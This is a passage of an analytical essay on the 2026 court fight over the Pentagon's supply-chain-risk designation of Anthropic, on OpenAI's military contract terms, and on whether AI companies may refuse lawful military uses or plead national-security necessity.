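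CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Read this way, neither word implies a bad motive, so the court considered Anthropic's conduct and not its reasons.

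Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic fell outside the definition. In the passages CCIA quotes, she argued that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts "through deceptive means". She also objected that the majority's reading treats manipulation as a certainty, rather than a risk, whenever a contractor is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She didn't need to rule on free speech because she had decided that the law didn't authorize the designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the earlier hearing she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

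Henderson's argument seems stronger. Suppose a company sells the Army a mapping program with a licence for 500 users, and the program turns away the 501st. By the majority's definitions this is manipulation, because the company has controlled how its product works in order to decline a request. The majority could reply that nobody would think national security required banning such a company. That is surely true of maps, but it means suppliers are protected mainly by the Secretary's judgement, and this case is about whether his judgement was sound. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

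The majority was right, though, that a commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work, even if the reason for a failure would be honourable.

### Where the cases stand

Both rulings remain in place because they concern different measures. Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was consistent with Lin's ruling, because the designation under the 2018 Act was still in force and she had no power to review it.

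On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, too late to get a quick answer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. Morse predicts that the court will grant the request, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order of March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected the government to appeal the August judgment as well.

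### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day that Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. Its published account of the deal lists red lines that sound much like Anthropic's, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI described "safety theater".

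Unlike the contract Anthropic wanted, OpenAI's lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. It also names laws and policies that the Pentagon must follow. One clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy is a 2023 directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the clause mostly repeats restrictions the Pentagon had already set for itself.

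OpenAI's contract may still limit how the Pentagon uses its models. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but OpenAI says the contract binds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed. If a court agreed, a future secretary could loosen the rules for other companies' models but not for OpenAI's. OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a drone that must fly without a connection.

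The wording on surveillance drew heavy criticism, and in early March the two sides amended it. The new terms forbid intentional surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This addresses the practice that worried Amodei and probably rules out some things the law permits. But how much the terms forbid depends heavily on the meaning of "intentional" and "deliberate".

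An analyst at a combatant command who is looking for a foreign agent's courier might want to buy a week of location data for the 40,000 phones that passed through an American port, and have a model search it for suspicious journeys. Most of the phones would belong to Americans. Under an "any lawful use" clause with nothing added, the only question is whether the purchase is legal. Under Anthropic's terms, there is a strong argument that this is mass surveillance of Americans. Under OpenAI's amended terms, the analyst could argue that the target is a foreigner and that the search deliberately tracks nobody else, though a lawyer for one of the phones' owners would dispute this.

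In all three cases, the analyst and the Pentagon's lawyers would interpret the contract first. Anthropic would probably learn of the search from press reports, if at all. OpenAI's cleared engineers might notice it, and the company says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The public cannot check whether those engineers can see how the Pentagon uses the model. If they can, and are willing to object, the looser wording in OpenAI's contract could protect people more than the stricter wording in Anthropic's.

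### The case for a supplier's freedom to refuse

Sellers may normally choose what they sell and on what terms. A scaffolding firm can forbid customers to hang a crane from its scaffolding, and a customer who needs to do so can go elsewhere. The Pentagon was in much the same position, since Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors to choose from. Lawfare adds that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to drop a supplier. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could use whichever AI company it liked.

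This freedom matters more when the product may help to kill people. The law permits many acts that a decent person might decline to assist, and "lawful" is a particularly weak standard where Congress hasn't updated the law to address the technology. If a company must help with everything lawful or be treated as a danger to the nation, its moral objections carry no weight once it has taken its first military contract. Careful companies would have good reason to avoid military work, and the Pentagon would have to buy from less careful ones.

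The manufacturer also knows things about the model that the customer doesn't. The Pentagon tests every Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before using it, but testers can only try the situations they think of. A company that has watched its model fail in odd ways during training has evidence the testers lack. If it warns that the model isn't ready to fire weapons unsupervised, that warning is useful to the Pentagon even when it is unwelcome.

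The two limits may not have restricted the military much. WFMD, a radio station in Maryland, reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic was refusing two uses that nobody had requested.

### The case against a company veto

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can do much about a clause in a private company's terms of service. If the country has debated a policy and lawfully adopted it, a firm that withholds the means to carry it out substitutes its own opinion for the public's. People who admire Anthropic's opinions might object if another company refused to let the Army use its model to enforce civil rights laws, or to defend an ally the company's founder disliked.

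The comparison with scaffolding also fails if there are very few suppliers. Suppose only four companies can build a model good enough for some military task, and all four forbid it. The military then can't do the task, although no public body has decided against it. This didn't happen in 2026, because Anthropic's rivals were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. But the military had come to rely on Claude in its classified work, and until it could switch, Anthropic's refusal had more force than a refusal by one vendor among many.

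Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the government's case more moderately than Hegseth did. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, and was the only outsider to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. He grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor that takes the business, becomes essential to military missions and then keeps control over lawful uses, because this leaves officers uncertain about what they may do. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed legal definition, so even a well-meaning officer could be unsure whether a particular search was allowed.

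This is a strong argument against some kinds of refusal. If a company states a limit before the sale, the government can weigh it and buy elsewhere. But a company that adds a limit once the military depends on its product, or that reserves a right to approve operations while they are under way, takes a share in decisions that belong to officials. Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the beginning, and the Pentagon asked to change them. The real-time exceptions that Michael described would have given Anthropic a share in those decisions, and he was right to reject them, but rejecting them would have been enough.

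Congress had not voted to conduct mass surveillance or to let Claude fire weapons, which also weakens the worry about voters. The "any lawful use" policy came from a memorandum by one appointed official. If Congress wants to deny suppliers any say in how the military uses AI, it can pass a law, and companies that dislike the law can stop selling to the military.

### What the dispute means for AI executives

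The judges in both courts decided whether officials had stayed within their powers. They did not rule on moral responsibility, although a group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic. An illegal punishment would not show that Anthropic was morally right to refuse, nor would the lawful loss of a contract show that it was wrong.

This dispute weakens the idea that executives borrow a public mandate, because both Hegseth and Amodei rejected it. They agreed that military decisions belong to the state. An executive who disclaims that authority when refusing a request can't easily claim it when something goes wrong.

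A mandate would also have made Amodei's refusal harder to defend. On Walzer's account, leaders who keep their hands clean may fail in the duties of their office, while the rest of us are probably free to stay out of such work. A private citizen who "cannot in good conscience" do a job has a good reason to turn it down, but a general who said the same of a lawful order would have a reason to resign. Defenders of the borrowed mandate can still defend the narrower task of judging what a model can safely do, and Amodei's emails about weapons fit that description well. But his objection to surveillance went beyond it, and the Pentagon didn't want to be bound even by his judgement about weapons.

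The courts treated Anthropic as a private party with rights against the government. Even the majority in the D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning. American law lets the government restrict its employees' speech more than the public's, and courts have extended some of this power to cover contractors. Judge Lin held that those rules didn't apply, because the government had gone well beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would have won under them anyway. So the law may treat a contractor somewhat more like part of the state than it treats an ordinary citizen, but a contractor is still a private party. This supports the view that a contract gives no public mandate.

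The evidence on power is more mixed. Long before the argument began, Anthropic had shaped what the military could do with Claude by choosing how to train it and what it would refuse. No official made those choices, and testing could reveal only their results. That is influence over public policy, and an executive who has it should answer for how they use it. But an executive under the pressure Anthropic faced isn't much like a head of state. Once the model was on the Pentagon's systems, the company could do almost nothing with it, and the government could do the company serious harm. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm.

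The dispute also bears on whether partnerships hide who is responsible. The public knows about the December meeting, the two threats and the limits of Anthropic's control over Claude because the partners fell out and went to court. Even so, Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it didn't receive the formal decision under the 2018 Act until 19 March, 16 days after its date. The public still doesn't know what the unnamed executive asked about the overseas operation, or why. If Michael and Amodei had signed the draft they were "very close" to agreeing on 4 March, most of what is now public would probably still be secret.

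## Whether a company can plead national-security necessity

A hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard can plead necessity without holding any public office. So even if AI executives have no public mandate, they might still say that a wrongful act was the only way to protect the country. Anyone who pleads this makes four claims:

1. The threat is grave and near.
2. The wrongful act would avert it.
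3. Nothing less wrong would avert it.
4. The person who acts is well placed to judge.

The hiker can confirm most of this by looking at the snow, but an AI executive usually has to rely on forecasts and whatever officials choose to share.

Suppose a company sells the same model to an army at war and to 400 hospitals. Its engineers discover that a malicious web page can make the model leak any document it is reading. The chief executive tells the army, which uses the model to plan supply convoys, but doesn't tell the hospitals, because a public warning would reveal the flaw to the enemy. The hospitals go on exposing their patients' records for months. The executive admits that this wronged the patients but says that the war made it necessary.

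### Competition with China as an emergency

Most executives who talk about national security mean a broader threat than one war. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy, and the leading companies wrote largely about competition with China. The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes their submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", warned that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google said that policy decisions would settle a "global AI competition", and wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. It also complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks".

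Anthropic supported the goal of American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. It warned that an energy shortage might force developers to move abroad. But it also asked for more government testing, so that federal agencies could assess any powerful model quickly.

The companies were lobbying for policies rather than excusing a wrong, but an executive who pleads necessity would probably describe the threat in much the same way. That threat falls well short of Walzer's supreme emergency, an imminent threat to a community's survival, because being overtaken in a technology is very different from being conquered, and OpenAI put the danger as much as five years away.

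The threat would be graver if the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that this is possible. The leading country would have to limit the harm from its rivals' retaliation to a level it could accept, which is very hard against a country with nuclear weapons. They are discussing an American advantage, but China would face the same obstacle.

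Amodei's forecast to the Senate in July 2023 was closer to Walzer's standard. He said AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and that pausing American development would give power to adversaries. But a country can face grave dangers from AI without a rival overtaking it. If terrorists can use an American model to help make a biological weapon, building the next model faster won't necessarily make anyone safer.

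Someone who takes the competition very seriously could reply that we should ask when the last chance to act will come, not when the harm will arrive. A town has to repair its levee in summer even though the flood comes in winter. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead in AI might grow into a much larger one, because better models may help build their successors. If so, the last chance to act could pass years before anyone noticed the danger.

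I think the possibility that this is the last chance to act is a good reason to prepare early but a poor excuse for serious wrongs. Any year might turn out to be the last chance, so the emergency would never end, and Walzer meant his "supreme emergency" exception to be rare. Chinese executives could use the same argument to justify their own wrongs.

Walzer accepts a lower threshold for lesser wrongs in civilian life, so competition with China might still be grave enough to excuse a wrong less serious than killing. The executive who hid the flaw from the hospitals has a better case than one who cites that competition, because the war has already begun and the convoys are in danger now.

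### Whether removing safeguards makes a country safer

Even a grave threat doesn't justify an act that fails to reduce it. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts that AI creates real security problems, but asks whether this policy would solve them. For it to work, safety rules must slow companies down enough to matter, a burst of speed must produce a lasting lead, and winning the race must improve security more than giving up the rules harms it.

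Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spreads when companies publish their models, researchers change jobs or hackers steal secrets. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's best models in January 2025 with less powerful chips than American companies could buy.

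These figures are limited because scores can converge when both models are near the top of a scale, and public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026, and a lead can persist even if it stays small.

Abiri also argues that safety rules slow development less than companies suggest. China has its own rules, and the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. He points out that American regulators' median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That is good evidence that a well-funded regulator with deadlines works faster than one without them, but it doesn't show that companies move as fast under a regulator as they would with none. Abiri concedes that bad regulation can be expensive, and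 cites a banking law that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

Abiri's most important argument is that a country racing without safeguards accepts permanent risks in exchange for temporary benefits. Rules that make laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, help to keep dangerous viruses out of the wrong hands. If a country drops such rules to get a few months ahead, its rivals soon have the same technology, and the country has fewer defences against it.

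The best answer from people who think an American lead is vital is that even a short lead can be enough. Suppose an American company discovers a weakness in widely used encryption four months before a Chinese one does. Banks and armies then have four months to start replacing the encryption, whereas they would have no head start if the Chinese company found the weakness first and kept quiet. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that Abiri cites, has also argued that whoever leads first in AI gains advantages that compound. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had already used AI to strengthen their armies and their surveillance, and anyone who worries about that should care who leads.

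I find this a convincing reason to want a lead, but a much weaker reason to drop safeguards, because some of them protect the lead. A company that stops thieves from copying its model keeps its advantage for longer. Cutting the safety tests on a public chatbot may put it on sale five weeks sooner, but that doesn't help an army that already has the model.

Racing might also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Patell and Guest worry that if China came to believe an American breakthrough threatened its survival, it might attack first. They propose that the United States look for credible ways to show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy other countries. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. Promises of restraint may be hard to believe, since a future president could break them, and Patell and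 Guest don't claim that their proposal is the best strategy. But it is an alternative to racing, and an executive who says there was none would have to explain why it wouldn't work.

### How quickly rivals can replace a supplier

An executive may accept all this but argue more narrowly that the military depends on this particular company and would be in danger without it. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a rare chance to test that claim.

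On 6 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers for classified networks. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and about a week later Emil Michael said roughly 90% of the classified work had moved. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article Prensa Libre published in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

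The replacement therefore took about seven months. If rivals can take over a company's work that quickly, the company can plead that it was indispensable for seven months at most. In the invented case, the army should start looking for another supplier, or a repair, the day it learns of the flaw. Once it has one, the executive has no reason to keep the flaw from the hospitals. If nobody starts looking for a year, the executive and the army have prolonged the necessity themselves.

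The gap may be shorter than seven months for some work. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI won approval for classified systems in the same week as the ban, so the Pentagon already had one possible substitute. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor who said that ten of his firm's companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work within days and were replacing it, though starting to replace a model is much easier than finishing.

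For other work, seven months may be too short. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) relays the BBC's finding that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems aren't "plug and play" and that removing them is painful. Michael said in September that all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved off Claude months before, which could still be true if other systems kept using it. Seven months can also be a very long time in a war, so an executive whose company was irreplaceable from March to October might have a good plea for something it did in April.

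We also can't tell from the dates how good the substitutes were. Michael told Vincent that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and found Grok much faster than either. He had just spent months defending the switch, so he isn't a neutral witness. The official who got more done with Claude at home isn't much better evidence for the other side, because that official mainly complained that GenAI.mil couldn't build agents or connect to an email inbox, which may have little to do with which model is better.

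Even a worse substitute may be good enough. If analysts need 50 minutes with the new model to sort images that Claude sorted in 40, the army works more slowly, but the delay probably won't cause it to lose a battle. Someone who pleads necessity has to show that the substitute was worse by enough to let the threat through.

Anthropic could make that argument more plausibly about Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities. Martin reported that Amodei met senior officials at the White House in April to discuss it, and that both sides called the meeting productive. Officials evidently thought Mythos could do something other models couldn't, or at least that they couldn't ignore it. That would support a plea of necessity about Mythos as long as nobody else could match it, but not about something Anthropic did to keep an ordinary version of Claude in use. By December OpenAI had found weaknesses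 in internet cryptography independently of Anthropic, so another company could already do at least some of this work.

Another reply is that the plea applies to the industry as a whole. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic only because OpenAI, Google and others were willing to step in. If every company had refused, the Pentagon would have had no replacement, so perhaps the country's need for AI companies in general excuses what each of them does.

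A country's need for an industry doesn't by itself excuse a wrong committed by one company in it. A country can't survive without farmers, but a farmer who poisons a river to save money on waste disposal isn't excused, because the industry can produce food without that wrong. A company that appeals to the need for its whole industry has to show that the industry couldn't do its job unless companies committed wrongs of the kind in question. If that were true, it would be a reason for Congress to change the rules for everyone, after a public debate in which the people likely to suffer could object.

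A company that pleads necessity cannot easily use the familiar defence that a less careful rival would take the work. If a rival would do the work, the country could have got it without this company.

### Who is in a position to judge

A defence minister deciding whether to warn the hospitals could ask an intelligence agency whether the enemy already knew about the flaw, and ask the health ministry how many patients were at risk. If the answers conflicted, the minister could send people back to find out more. The minister might later have to defend the decision to a legislature or a court. The executive understands the flaw better than anyone in government, but knows only as much about the war as the army is willing to share. The executive also has a private reason for silence, since hospitals that hear about the flaw may cancel their contracts.

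Hall doubts that even ministers should trust themselves with such judgements. He quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who said that much of what passed for necessity in history was "merely princely wilfulness". In the usual ticking-bomb story, the leader knows the prisoner planted the bomb and that torture will reveal where it is. Real officials can only suspect they have the right person, and torture often produces false information. Advisers will always say that this time the act really is necessary, so Hall thinks a responsible leader will be very hard to persuade.

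Hall adds that leaders are bad judges in their own case. The sociologist Max Weber saw vanity as the main threat to good politics, because power lets people feel that they are steering history. The theory of dirty hands can encourage that vanity by presenting a leader who does something terrible as having nobly sacrificed a clear conscience for everyone else. Most torturers have thought they were protecting the public. Hall concludes that when leaders rely on private judgement, they bypass the institutions people created to protect themselves from this kind of mistake.

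Hall is writing about politicians who are considering violence, so his argument may be too strict for smaller wrongs. But most of his reasons apply at least as well to AI executives. They too can enjoy feeling that they are shaping history, and unlike most ministers, they may own shares that will rise if they decide one way. Hall also doubts that citizens can judge a leader's plea afterwards, because they rarely have the relevant information, and they usually have even less about a company.

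One objection is that scepticism can also get people killed. If the enemy really would have destroyed a convoy, an executive who warned the hospitals because necessity is "often falsely invoked" would have made a terrible mistake. Hall partly accepts this. He agrees with Weber that refusing to act merely to keep one's hands clean is self-indulgent, and he allows that a careful politician might still conclude that they faced a rare, real emergency. His argument is about how hard it should be to reach that conclusion.

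An agency's request may supply only part of the judgement that the executive lacks. If the army asks the company to keep quiet, the executive has good evidence that people who know about the war consider silence important. But the army may know very little about the hospitals, and it has no strong reason to find out, since the patients' losses won't appear in its reports. So nobody may weigh the convoys against the patients, even if the army judges that secrecy helps the convoys and the executive judges that the flaw is serious.

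A request deserves more weight if the official who makes it has to weigh whether it is necessary and answer for that judgment. The 2018 law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic is a useful model. As the D.C. Circuit explains, the head of an agency has to put the finding of necessity in writing, and the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the agency acts. In urgent cases, the agency can act first and give notice as soon as practicable.

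A similar procedure for the hospitals would require an official to record why silence was necessary and why a partial warning, such as advice to keep the model off the web for a while, wouldn't be enough. The hospitals would learn the truth as soon as the danger had passed, and could then challenge the decision. An executive who complied with a request made this way would have a much better plea than one who acted on a phone call from a general.

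Officials misjudge necessity too. In one week of February 2026 they treated Anthropic as both essential and a threat. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, a direct competitor, saying that he didn't think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. Michael said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". But after Hegseth formally declared that removing Claude was necessary for national security, the military kept using it in a war for about seven months. Withdrawing gradually can be sensible, but it suggests that the danger was less pressing than the declaration implied.

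The courts disagreed about how badly the officials had judged. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of reasons for its actions "slim". The D.C. Circuit held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, but judges who defer this much may miss some mistakes.

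None of this makes the executive a better judge than the officials. But Anthropic could sue, and a court could make the government produce its reasons and let everyone see how weak they were. The 400 hospitals can't challenge a decision they haven't been told about.
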